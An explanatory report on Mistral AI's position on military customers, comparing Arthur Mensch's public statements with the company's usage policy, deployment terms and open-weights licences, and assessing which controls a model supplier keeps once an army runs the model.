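# Mistral's refusal to weigh in on how defence customers use its AI

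## What did Arthur Mensch say about military customers, and in what setting?

On 28 May 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral AI, told the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) that armies, not Mistral, decide how to use the company's technology. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said (AFP, *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence*, 2026). AFP interviewed him on the sidelines of Mistral's first conference, the AI Now Summit, at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris. By then, American AI developers were at odds with their government or their own staff over military uses of their models.

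Mistral develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and sells software based on them to companies and governments. Mensch founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. By May 2026 it employed about 1,000 people and was aiming for 1 billion euros of revenue by the end of the year, Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

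Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, AFP reported, and the company has active contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. At the target revenue, that would be 100 to 150 million euros a year. Defence is probably also a large part of Mistral's sales to governments, since Mensch estimated from memory at the inquiry that public bodies account for about 20 percent of software revenue. However, some of the defence money may come from private manufacturers. On the day of the interview, Mistral announced a five-year partnership with one such manufacturer, Airbus. The partnership includes Airbus's defence business and runs "from initial design to on-board capabilities", according to Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026).

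### How a model reaches an army

An army can obtain a language model in several ways, and the supplier stays more involved in some than in others. The most familiar is to send requests over a network to a model on the supplier's computers. In on-premises deployment, the customer runs the model on its own computers. Mistral sells both, and Mensch told the inquiry that the company can install its software on the customer's machines and charge a licence fee. In edge deployment, the model runs on the device that uses it, such as a drone, without needing a remote server.

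Mistral also began by giving away models with open weights, which Mensch usually calls "open source". Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model without the developer's involvement. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on new data, which changes how it behaves.

Suppliers that want to restrict their customers can publish a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the products. They can also run a safety stack, meaning filters, classifiers and monitoring around the model. With governments, much also depends on the contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to stop the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) from using its systems for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which select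 and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The dispute went to court when Anthropic sued. It also involves "any lawful use" terms and a supply chain risk designation. An "any lawful use" term lets a government use a model for every purpose the law allows, though the wording varies between contracts. A supply chain risk designation is a formal US finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude the product.

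In France, Mistral deals mainly with AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, which manages the ministry's agreement with the company. The ministry set up AMIAD in 2024 to speed up the armed forces' use of AI. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, France has favoured Mistral over foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for language models.

### The claims in the AFP interview

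Mensch's broadest claim was that deployment and usage lie outside Mistral's role. He argued that the defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" to decide than a company that supplies one particular technology. He also asked who Mistral was to tell soldiers, who know their job and its dangers, what they may do.

The arguments from expertise and legitimacy cover different customers. Any competent army knows its job, whatever government it serves, so expertise would be a reason to defer to all of them, while legitimacy is a reason to defer only to the ministries that have it. Mensch spoke to AFP of "the defence ministry" in the singular, evidently meaning the French one, and he does not extend the argument to anyone else in the published quotations.

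Mensch said Mistral's responsibility lies in choosing whom it works with, and he guaranteed customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". So Mistral makes its ethical decision before the sale. That decision applies only to customers who sign an agreement, since Mistral doesn't choose who downloads an open-weights model.

The AFP interview does not define "total sovereignty". Mensch came closer in a CNBC interview published five days later, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), where he said that independence from other providers matters a good deal to Mistral's defence customers. He described the company's work with Singapore as a strategy under which the state could go on producing the technology even if Mistral disappeared. These remarks suggest the guarantee is that nobody abroad can cut an army off from a system it fights with, and perhaps that Mistral cannot either. Keeping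 that promise would leave Mistral with fewer ways to object later to how customers use its AI.

Mensch also talked about guardrails, by which he meant making sure "that the model behaves the way you've told it to" and takes no "unreasonable actions". These guardrails protect the customer from a model that misbehaves, but they don't address harmful instructions from the customer.

Mensch's answer to a question about AI escaping human control leaves a similar gap, since it doesn't make clear who can unplug the systems. He said the idea made "absolutely no sense" because "we can unplug" the systems that Mistral deploys. The French was *on peut les débrancher*, and *on* can mean "we" or people in general. Where an army runs the model on its own computers, soldiers are presumably the ones who can unplug it.

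### The French and English versions

AFP (2026) also published the interview in French, presumably with Mensch's original words, and the difference in wording affects how strong his position looks. In French he said that these choices are *pas de notre ressort*, meaning outside the company's remit. "Not our business" is a fair translation, but it can sound indifferent in English, while the French phrase is about who has the authority to decide.

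AFP's own summaries diverge further. In English, the agency wrote that Mistral "would not weigh in", which predicts how the company will behave. In French, it wrote that Mistral *n'a pas à influer* on deployment choices, meaning roughly that it is not Mistral's place to influence them. Mensch's quoted words fit the French summary better, and they do not include a promise in either language never to object to anything.

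The line about soldiers also differs, but less. In English, Mensch asks who Mistral is to tell them "what they're allowed to do". The French is *ce qui peut être fait*, "what can be done", which could mean what is permitted or what is technically feasible. Permission is the likelier meaning given the rest of the interview, and Mensch had told the parliamentary inquiry that explaining what the technology can reliably do is part of Mistral's job.

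The most important practical difference concerns weapons. According to the French version, Mistral deploys (*déploie*) small models that can go into weapons systems or defence systems such as drones to make them more autonomous. According to the English version, such models "could be built into" weapons systems. Both sentences are AFP's own wording, with no quotation marks around them. The French sentence describes Mistral as already deploying small models but leaves open whether any of them is inside a weapon, so neither version is evidence that a Mistral model is steering an armed drone.

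Other sources do show that Mistral is working in that direction. France's Ministère des Armées listed robotics and embedded models among the research subjects of its planned partnership with the company. At the Paris Air Forum in June, Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the partnership with Mistral was preparing for AI in "civil and military products", according to the transcript *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026). More autonomy does not by itself make a weapon fully autonomous, and the French government treats the two cases separately. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it called for a ban on fully autonomous systems whose compatibility with international law nobody could guarantee, and for rules on weapons with some autonomy.

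AFP has a commercial tie to Mistral, and perhaps an interest in its success. Under an agreement between the two, Mistral's chatbot draws on AFP articles to answer users. AFP disclosed this in both versions. Mensch had made the main claims under oath sixteen days earlier, so they do not depend on AFP alone.

### The testimony of 12 May

Mensch spoke at the parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, asked him what ethical limits Mistral had set itself, and mentioned Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mensch's answer, as the Assemblée nationale recorded it, is more detailed than anything in the AFP interview.

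Mensch said that Mistral, unlike some other companies, claims no *droit de regard* (a right to look into something and have a say in it) over how the armed forces ministry ultimately uses its products. He said the army decides "sovereignly" and has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. This argument from legitimacy is more definite than the one in the AFP interview because it rests on an elected government's control of its army, so it would not apply to an army without such a government behind it.

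He also said Mistral has a duty to advise, and that from the start of a project it can explain how the tools work and how reliable they are. He said its products leave the important decisions to people. Because people tend to get lazy when a machine does the thinking, about ten designers work on how users interact with the software and try to keep them alert. This design work influences how officers reach decisions, even if Mistral never forbids one. But Mensch presented it as good product design and did not make human control a condition of sale.

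Mensch said that Mistral works with the French ministry and with France's allies, and that export controls apply because the technology has both civilian and military uses. This suggests that the state makes many of the decisions about which customers Mistral accepts. He did not name any country or armed force that Mistral would refuse, either then or to AFP, and the company does not appear to have published a list since.

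Mensch then assured the inquiry that armies today use AI reasonably and within the limits of what it can do, but he gave no examples. The assurance is also a little awkward because he claims no right to look into final use, although a company that advises on projects will see some of what its customers do.

Mistral leaves the rules for autonomous weapons to the ministry, but Mensch argues in public for fielding such weapons. He told the inquiry that the Russian army uses AI on a large scale in drones, and that France's conventional deterrence would fall short without AI-enabled countermeasures. He called the deployment of AI indispensable, "in autonomous systems in particular".

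### The remarks to reporters on the same day

Mensch repeated the argument about adversaries on 28 May, in remarks to reporters that were separate from the AFP interview. They asked him about Pope Leo, who had criticised the use of AI in warfare three days earlier. Mensch replied that everyone at Mistral was for peace but that Europe's adversaries were using AI and were threatening, so "we do need to have our own capabilities", according to Reuters' *Mistral rejects Pope Leo criticism of AI military use* (2026). A later version of the story, CNA's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*, has the same quotation and adds that Mistral supplies the French military.

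Mensch argued to Reuters that Europe should have military AI, while his comments to AFP were about who decides how armies use it. The threat from Russia, however serious, does not settle whether a supplier may set conditions. Someone could accept that Europe needs these tools and still want the supplier to rule out certain uses in the contract. Anthropic took roughly this position, selling to the Pentagon while objecting to particular uses.

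### Later statements and reactions

Mensch does not seem to have withdrawn or narrowed the position later in 2026. At the Paris Air Forum, the host described his role as giving advice without a *droit de regard* (right of oversight). According to the summary published with *Airbus and Mistral AI*, he provides tools and expertise to the French forces and leaves decisions about deployment to the state. He was more specific there about the work, which he divided into two kinds. One is using AI to make systems more autonomous, above all against adversaries whose systems are also becoming more autonomous. The other is combining data from different places on the battlefield to help commanders decide. In July, according to *Who Controls AI?* (2026), he made the sovereignty argument again without applying it to weapons, saying that open-source AI lets countries "own" and adapt a technology they would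 otherwise rent.

*A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he accused some American rivals of using the safety debate as "a cover for the negligence" in their own work. He was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and had business customers in mind. But he conceded that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and said that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor them. Mistral also sells agents to armies, and in May, speaking to AFP, he had recommended them for military headquarters and for tactical coordination on the battlefield. His admission makes his duty to advise look more demanding than it did in the spring, since an army can only decide well about a tool if someone has told it how the tool goes wrong.

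The most concrete information about use came from the customer's side. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an article based on an interview with Alain Droniou of AMIAD, reports that the ministry uses its partnership with Mistral to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run the robotic unit Pendragon. Drafting contracts is office work, but RSIS describes Pendragon as a project to create a combat unit that includes autonomous robots. The French verb for what Mistral's technology does there, *piloter*, can mean steering the robots or managing the unit, and it doesn't establish whether a model has any part in choosing targets.

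Critics have published little about the AFP statement itself. The nearest thing to a critique, The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026), deals with the remarks to reporters. It points out that Mensch was defending an existing line of business, as the revenue figures confirm. It also says that both Mensch and the Pope reject offensive use of AI, but the quotation from Mensch does not support that. He spoke of threatening adversaries and Europe's need for its own capabilities, and did not rule out any kind of operation. His statement to AFP the same day implies that ruling one out would be up to the ministry.

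## What do Mistral's own published terms say about military use?

Mistral sells AI to armed forces, but its published terms appear to forbid military use. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in force since 28 November 2025, bars users from generating content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". On that wording alone, the French navy would break the policy whenever it used Mistral's AI to plan a mission.

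The policy's scope removes most of the contradiction. It covers products that people reach through Mistral's own platform and applications, such as the public chatbot and Mistral AI Studio, the company's service for developers and businesses. It does not cover Mistral's open-source models or products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. The ban therefore hardly applies to an army that runs Mistral's software on its own computers, which armies with secret material would probably want to do anyway.

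### What the ban covers

Mistral put the ban under the heading "Illegal activities", in a list of examples that also includes drug trafficking and human trafficking. This leaves some doubt about whether it stops a state's army from using even the public chatbot for lawful work. It probably does, because the same item also names managing and operating critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water, which is legal. Mistral seems to want nobody to use its hosted products for work that could physically hurt people, even if the work is legal.

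The phrase "content related to" is also very broad. Taken literally, it would cover a school essay on the battle of Verdun, which is presumably not the intention. In practice Mistral decides what counts, and it also has discretion over the penalty, since a violation "may" lead to suspension or closure of the account and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities.

The first of the policy's three opening principles is that "technology should be as neutral as possible". This commits Mistral to very little. It is a statement of belief about how the company builds and offers its services, and a customer could hardly sue over it. Mistral also departs from it later in the policy by banning hate speech, misinformation and harmful conspiracy theories, which a strictly neutral supplier would not ban, although the words "as possible" leave room for this. The principle also does not oblige the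 company to treat all armies alike, and Mensch has said that Mistral chooses its customers.

The second principle is closer to his position on defence. Mistral wants to minimise abuse, but it also trusts users to define and use controls that suit their own priorities. That would mean an army sets its own limits.

### Later versions of the policy

Mistral has issued a newer version, dated 11 June 2026. *Change record* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, lists three changes, none of which concerns military use. Mistral replaced the chatbot's old name, Le Chat, with Vibe, moved reports of violations to a web form, and replaced its promise to investigate reports promptly with one to act "as soon as possible". Mistral then added a table of contents on 3 September and deleted one word from a menu five days later, and ConductAtlas found that neither edit changed the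 substance.

The text that ConductAtlas captured in May included the ban, and none of the later edits seems to have changed it, so it almost certainly still stands. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* also still listed the exclusion for models outside Mistral's platform in September.

The current text forbids users to compromise the security of any third party, which includes "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities", as ConductAtlas quotes it. This clause matters to armed forces because military cyber units do both. It is missing from the November 2025 version, and none of the edits that ConductAtlas logged from May onwards accounts for it, so Mistral probably added it before May. Like the rest of the policy, it does not bind a cyber unit that runs the model on its own computers.

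### Models on the customer's own computers

Mistral has separate terms for on-premises deployment. The version that took effect on 25 March mostly protects the company's revenue and trade secrets (Mistral AI, 2026). Customers who pay by quantity, such as the number of users or pages, must report their usage every quarter. If anyone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the customer must tell Mistral immediately.

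Mistral may also audit the customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, during the agreement and for a year after it ends. It can do this itself or choose an outside auditor. The customer has to hand over documents and give access to its premises and computer systems.

If the audit reveals unauthorised use, Mistral may charge the customer the unpaid fees or order it to destroy unauthorised copies. A customer in breach also pays for the audit. These remedies suit a ministry that bought the software for 1,000 people and gave it to 5,000, but they make little sense for one that used a fully paid copy to choose a target, because it owes no fees and has no unauthorised copies to destroy.

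The audit's stated aim is to check compliance with the whole agreement, not only the number of users, and Mistral keeps any other remedy that the agreement or the law gives it. If a contract forbade a particular military purpose, an auditor could in principle look for breaches of that term. But the published terms contain almost no limits on purpose.

Audio products are the exception. In March Mistral added a clause requiring customers who run products that generate sound, such as voice-cloning tools, on their own machines to follow its usage policy. Mistral was evidently worried about fraud and impersonation, which the clause mentions, but the clause applies the whole policy, including the ban on military content. Read literally, the terms let an army use a text model on its own server to draft an attack order, but not use a Mistral voice model to read the order aloud.

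A lawyer for the army could argue that the usage policy excludes customer infrastructure, so the promise to follow it requires nothing of the army there. But that reading would make the promise meaningless, and courts generally try to avoid such results. It seems unlikely that Mistral added the clause with armies in mind.

The terms for customer infrastructure also incorporate the duties under AI law set out in Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025). Mistral may withdraw a model that EU law classes as posing "systemic risk" if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable. Customers must report serious incidents with such a model to Mistral within 48 hours. These duties could give Mistral some knowledge of how a customer uses a model, and a reason to step in. However, they apply only to products that AI law covers, and they concern large-scale risks from the model, so an ordinary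 military operation would not obviously trigger them.

Mistral's current classifications make this power even less important. Mistral AI's legal page *Mistral Large 3.0* lists that model as an ordinary general-purpose one. For its successor, Large 4, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* found no classification in the company's documents.

Some of the wording may have changed since. ConductAtlas lists updates on 26 September 2026 to Mistral's commercial terms, terms of service and additional product terms, but does not describe them.

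### Cloud providers and resellers

An army can also buy Mistral's models through a cloud provider or reseller, and Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover those purchases. The terms took effect on 28 May, the day Mensch told AFP that usage was not Mistral's business.

Under these terms, customers may not use the products in a way that violates the law, including sanctions and export controls, or "any of our policies". The usage policy bans warfare, but it excludes partners' infrastructure as well as customers' own, so customers promise to obey a policy that does not apply to them. The exception is the audio clause, which appears in these terms too.

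The section on suspension gives Mistral a much stronger power, which is to suspend or end access if continued use "could cause risk or harm to Mistral AI, our users, or anyone else". Weapons are meant to harm someone else, so on a literal reading Mistral could cut off almost any army that fights with its products. Once the agreement ends, the customer must stop using the products and has seven days to destroy its copies and certify that it has. This power is hard to reconcile with the sovereignty that Mensch guaranteed to armies the same day. Mistral presumably wrote the clause for ordinary businesses, and any army that relied on these terms would be wise to have it removed.

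Mistral would also struggle to find out when to use this power. It states that it has no access to the infrastructure or to the customer's data. Customers may turn off any output filters it provides, but they then take sole responsibility for what the model produces. The audit right covers only customers who buy through a reseller and run the product on their own infrastructure. It requires thirty business days' notice and an independent auditor, who checks that the customer has complied with the licence and deleted its copies after termination.

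### The licences of the open-weights models

Someone who downloads an open-weights model needs no contract with Mistral beyond the model's licence. Requirements for businesses vary across Mistral's current licences, but none of the licences prohibits military use.

Mistral's most permissive terms are those of Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the software for any purpose, provided that they keep the legal notices. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced a compact model under this licence in March 2026. Mistral had already used the licence for Large 3 and the small Ministral models, which it released together in Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. Small models matter most for weapons because they are suited to running on the device itself. An arms manufacturer could put one into a product without asking Mistral, and Mistral could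 not revoke the licence just because it disliked the product.

Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, has a modified version of the MIT licence, another permissive standard. The model's page on the company's site, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), names the licence and lists no prohibited uses. The modification makes exceptions for companies with large revenue, according to the fuller model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*.

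The card also prohibits users from infringing, misappropriating or otherwise violating anyone's rights, "including intellectual property rights". This would be a strange way to regulate warfare, since "infringe" and "misappropriate" are the usual language of copyright and patent disputes. In theory, though, someone could argue that an unlawful killing violates a third party's rights.

One source contradicts this account. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories*, the Medium 3.5 card strictly bans several uses, including "use in the development of weapons". Neither of Mistral's two pages for the model contains such a sentence. The quotation has several gaps, and ConductAtlas has also withheld clauses of Mistral's usage policy that it once published. Mistral may have removed the ban from an earlier version of the card, or ConductAtlas may have made a mistake. Unless the ban appears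 on one of Mistral's own pages, it is safer to assume that the licence doesn't contain it.

On 31 October 2026 Mistral marked Medium 3.5 and Large 3 as deprecated, and now tells customers to use Large 4 for new projects. Anyone who has downloaded the older models can keep using them. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and the examples on its model card use eight graphics processors, according to news.at, so it is suited to a data centre or a headquarters rather than a drone. Mistral published Large 4's weights on 29 October under its own Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License.

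That licence is stricter than Apache 2.0, but its extra restrictions are commercial. A company that wants to offer Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Organisations don't need one to use the model internally or to build it into particular functions of products for end users, according to Arab 48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026). A defence ministry could therefore run Large 4 for its own staff, and a defence company could probably build it into command software. Mistral offers no warranty, so users are left to judge whether the model suits the job.

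Mistral AI released some earlier models under its Research License, which allows free use only for research. An army would have needed a further licence to use one of those models in operations, but the same rule applied to civilian users such as banks.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that publishing the weights assures users that they will keep access even if a developer changes its policies, according to Arab 48. He also conceded that it makes access very hard to restrict, including for people who want to do harm. Assured access is valuable to an army that fears a foreign supplier might cut it off, but it requires the developer to give up control over everyone else who downloads the model, including that army's enemies.

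### A product with limits on purpose

Mistral does restrict how customers use one of its products, a variant of Large 4 specialised for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. Unlike the public version of Large 4, this variant is reserved for selected partners, who must pass checks and make contractual commitments, according to KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs*. Arab 48 reports that one commitment is to test only systems the partners own or have explicit permission to examine. The partners include Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company.

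Mistral does sometimes concern itself with usage. When it judged a tool dangerous enough, it vetted the customers and also told them what they could use it for. This is compatible with Mensch's argument for leaving armies alone, which is about their legitimacy. Still, if Mistral can write "only systems you may lawfully test" into a contract with a security firm, it could write a comparable limit for a weapon.

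### One request by four routes

If an officer asks a Mistral model to help plan an attack on an enemy position, the published terms that apply depend on how the request reaches the model.

| Route | Published terms | Does the ban on military content apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot (Vibe, formerly Le Chat) | Consumer terms and usage policy | Yes |
| Paid interface on Mistral's computers | Commercial terms, additional terms and usage policy | Yes |
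| Ministry server | Terms for customer infrastructure | No, except for audio products |
| Downloaded open-weights model | The model's licence | No |

The officer would probably breach more than one rule by using the public chatbot to plan an attack. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) are for personal use, and the planning would be part of the officer's job. Outside the EU, users accept the usage policy along with Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union*. Mistral could close the account in either case.

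The ban also applies to customers who pay for access. The terms that Mistral AI published in November 2025 require organisations using Mistral's infrastructure to follow the usage policy, and say the company may monitor them by automated means. The standard terms do not exempt ministries, though a ministry could negotiate an exemption.

The same request to the same model breaches none of Mistral's published terms on use when the model runs on the ministry's server. If the ministry had bought the software through a reseller, the partner terms would apply instead, which include a broad right of suspension. If the model was downloaded, Mistral may not know that the officer exists. An officer in an army that Mistral would refuse as a customer would have the same rights under the licence as a French officer.

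The published rules are therefore strictest for the public chatbot and the paid interface, where serious military planning is least likely to happen. Mistral's terms don't give a reason. The company can see what happens on its own computers and may prefer not to make rules that it can't check. It may also expect to lose defence customers if it imposed a general ban. Whether it could technically enforce such rules is a separate question.

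### The contracts that nobody has published

A defence ministry's contract with Mistral can differ from the standard terms. The terms for customer infrastructure supplement a main agreement and an order form, and the terms for partners apply "unless otherwise agreed in writing". Mistral's military contracts are not public, and they may add or remove limits.

Some changes to the public terms would be unsurprising. A ministry would probably not want an auditor chosen by Mistral inside a classified facility. To use a service on Mistral's computers, it would need an exemption from the ban on military content. A contract could also forbid something the public terms allow, such as using a model in a fully autonomous weapon.

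The news site Trending Topics reported that Mistral would not say whether its contracts exclude mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The company does not appear to have answered since. It may be silent because the contracts have no such exclusions, or because of ordinary confidentiality, since either party might have reasons to keep the terms secret.

Mensch's testimony that Mistral claims no right to oversee the French ministry's use is better evidence. It makes it unlikely that the contract strictly limits what the ministry may use the AI for, since Mistral would have no way to check compliance. Such limits are still possible, because a contract can forbid a use without giving either party a right to inspect. Mensch did not describe the contract's text, and he was speaking about the French ministry, so the terms for Singapore and Luxembourg are even less certain.

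## Which controls can a supplier keep over a model once an army runs it?

A supplier can control how an army uses its model mainly by choosing its customers, writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse some requests, running filters around it, placing staff with the customer, logging and auditing use, withholding updates, and ending access. Most of these controls work only while the supplier can see how the model is used or operate part of the system, and it loses much of that ability when the army runs the model on its own computers. Even if one of Mistral's unpublished contracts contains a strict limit, enforcing it would depend largely on the army's cooperation.

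### How each control works

Mensch puts most weight on choosing customers. The supplier turns away buyers it distrusts. To do this, it needs to know who the buyer is and whether the buyer will pass the model on, but it does not need to see the model in use. But the supplier decides before the sale, and an army can start a war or come under a new government halfway through a contract.

A contract clause can forbid particular purposes and set out what happens after a breach. To enforce it, the supplier must be able to identify the customer and learn about breaches, for example from an auditor or a newspaper. The clause binds the customer even if the supplier can't see how the model is used, and officials often keep to a contract because their own lawyers tell them to. But the clause doesn't change the software, which will still carry out forbidden requests.

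Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests by showing it examples and adjusting its parameters until it declines similar ones. These refusals work without any connection to the developer, who only has to control the training and be confident that the customer still runs the same version. They can also create conflict with the customer. According to a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, trained restrictions can make a supplier a risk.

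However, a model can respond only to the information it is given. A request to translate a phone call looks the same whether a court authorised the tap or an agency recorded a whole population. Refusals are therefore better at stopping a plainly objectionable request than a large programme made up of ordinary ones.

Filters can give a supplier some control over how a model is used. They are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The supplier can set them to look for patterns across many requests, and can change them without retraining the model. But it must either operate the computers that run the filters or trust the customer not to turn the filters off.

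A supplier's staff who work alongside the users can learn what a project is for, something software rarely detects. They need the customer's permission and, for secret work, a security clearance. They must also be free to tell the supplier what they have learned, which a clearance may prevent.

A log records who used the model, when and how much, and sometimes what they asked. A supplier that hosts the model already has some of this information because it needs it for billing. Mistral charges hosted customers by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, according to Mensch's testimony to the Assemblée nationale. Customers who run the software on their own machines pay a licence fee, which gives Mistral much less information about what they do. Mistral would have to audit them to find out more.

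The supplier can stop sending new versions and fixes, which requires no access to the customer's systems. This only puts pressure on the customer if it needs the updates and can't get equivalents elsewhere. The pressure builds slowly because the old version keeps running.

Ending access is the most drastic control. If the supplier runs the model, it can close the customer's account. Otherwise, it must control something the model needs to run, such as a licence key that expires. Without that control, the supplier can only demand that the customer stop using the model, and perhaps sue.

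### The controls under four forms of delivery

The table shows how many of these controls remain under each form of delivery.

| Control | Supplier's cloud | Customer's servers | Downloaded open weights | Small model on a drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the customer | Yes | Yes | No | First buyer only |
| Contract clause | Yes | Yes, but hard to check | Licence only | Yes, but hard to check |
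| Training the model to refuse | Yes | Until someone fine-tunes the model | Until someone fine-tunes the model | Little use |
| Filters | Yes | If the customer leaves them on | No | Hardly |
| Staff with the customer | If the customer agrees | If the customer agrees | No | During development |
| Logging and audit | Usage always, content sometimes | If the customer gives access | No | If the customer shares the logs |
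| Withholding updates | Yes | Yes, with a delay | Only from everyone at once | Yes, with a delay |
| Ending access | Immediately | On paper | No | On paper |

A supplier keeps almost all of these controls when the model runs in its own cloud, which helps to explain why OpenAI agreed only to a cloud deployment for the Pentagon. The entry for logging is more qualified because hosting a customer's data does not always entitle the supplier to read it. Business customers often insist on privacy, and armies have more reason than most to do the same.

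A supplier can deliver a model with filters and trained refusals to run on the customer's servers, but fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, and whoever runs the computers can switch off the filters. The supplier also keeps the legal right to end the agreement. In theory it could enforce that right with a licence key that expires, but an army would be reckless to rely on a headquarters system that a company could stop remotely, and the supplier couldn't send a stop command to a network with no outside connection.

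When an army downloads open weights, the supplier usually doesn't know who the user is, so it has nobody to vet, visit or cut off. It could ban military use in the licence, though Mistral's current licences don't. It could also stop publishing new models, but that would affect every bank and university that uses them. If the army hires the supplier to help with a downloaded model, the supplier regains some of the controls listed in the column for customers' servers.

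A drone's model may not converse at all. If its job is to recognise vehicles in camera images, it receives a picture and returns a label, so there is no request for it to refuse. The developer mainly exercises control earlier, by choosing what to train the model to recognise. Software could block an attack until an operator approves it, but the company that builds the weapon would normally write that software. Logs stay on the drone, and nobody can read them if it doesn't come back.

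A developer may also supply an army through a manufacturer. Mistral has an alliance with Helsing, a German defence company, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026). In such an arrangement, the developer chooses the manufacturer, which then decides which armies to supply, subject to export controls and its contract with the developer.

Updates probably matter more for a drone than for an office assistant. Enemies change their vehicles, camouflage and jamming, so a model that recognised targets well last year may do badly now. If the developer stopped retraining the model, it could become less useful within months. But this would do little to prevent a particular attack, since drones already in service would keep flying.

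### The French framework agreement

France's agreement with Mistral mostly fits the case where the model runs on the customer's servers. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of the three-year agreement on 16 December 2025. The agreement covers models, software and services. Mistral said it would deploy them on "France's own infrastructure" and fine-tune models on defence data to meet operational needs, according to Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

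The ministry had already run language models without a supplier's help. Since December 2024 it has offered its staff a platform called GenIAl, with a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The platform runs on the ministry's infrastructure and uses open-weights models, which the ministry replaces regularly. GenIAl had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has said whether GenIAl will include Mistral's proprietary models.

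In September 2025 the ministry inaugurated a classified supercomputer for more sensitive work at Suresnes, near Paris. AMIAD, which manages the Mistral agreement, also designs and deploys AI itself and hoped to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), a ministry text that a veterans' association republished. The ministry therefore has the computers, and is recruiting the staff, to manage without Mistral at least for a while.

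Under this arrangement Mistral gives up three of the eight controls almost completely. The ministry operates the machines, so it decides whether any filters run, and it holds the logs. Mistral has no evident means of switching the models off, although its contract may let it end the agreement. Mistral presents this as an advantage, promising "full control over critical data and technologies". Mensch told the inquiry that a country putting AI into essential services, above all defence, must make sure that nobody can cut off access.

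The ministry would probably have insisted on much of this whichever company it chose, and refused even a French supplier that asked for a remote off switch. LeMagIT reports that when the armed forces use software from outside Europe, they generally restrict it to non-sensitive work and run it in the ministry's own fortified data centres. Since June 2026 the ministry has also classed defence AI as an essential security interest of the nation (Ministère des Armées, *Intelligence artificielle : L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026).

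Mensch seems to agree with the ministry about what outsiders should see. He told the inquiry that nobody could contemplate letting Mythos, a model from Anthropic, scan the French army's code. He was worried about dependence on an American company, and a French company reading the same code would threaten French sovereignty less. But an army that keeps its work away from suppliers in general also keeps it away from a supplier that wants to check for abuse.

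Mistral keeps more influence over the fine-tuning. It said it would do this work itself, so it presumably has a say in which examples the models learn from and which requests they decline. It will have had to relax some refusals, since a model that declined to discuss weapons would be little use for planning naval missions. If AMIAD can fine-tune the models further on its own, Mistral's influence ends when it hands them over. AMIAD can certainly do so with open-weight models, but the published accounts don't settle whether it may do so with the proprietary ones.

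Fine-tuning also gives Mistral its best chance to learn what the ministry is doing. The people who prepare the data and test the model can hardly avoid finding out what the task is. Mistral's staff may do this work themselves, with security clearances and on the ministry's machines, or they may give AMIAD the tools and see very little. According to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), the two are doing joint research and turning some of Mistral's technology into products for French defence. So at least some of Mistral's engineers probably know a good deal about particular projects, though they may not be allowed to discuss them with Mensch.

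Mistral can also withhold updates. Its models can go out of date within months, so a ministry without updates would soon fall behind. But the ministry could use open-weights models from other developers, as it already does for GenIAl, or those that Mistral publishes.

Mistral has already chosen this customer, and the agreement is open to all the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry has identified 400 uses for AI, from weapons to human resources. Mistral could in principle have accepted only some of these, either by restricting uses in the contract or by choosing which products to supply. Mensch's testimony makes it unlikely that it did so in the contract.

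### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

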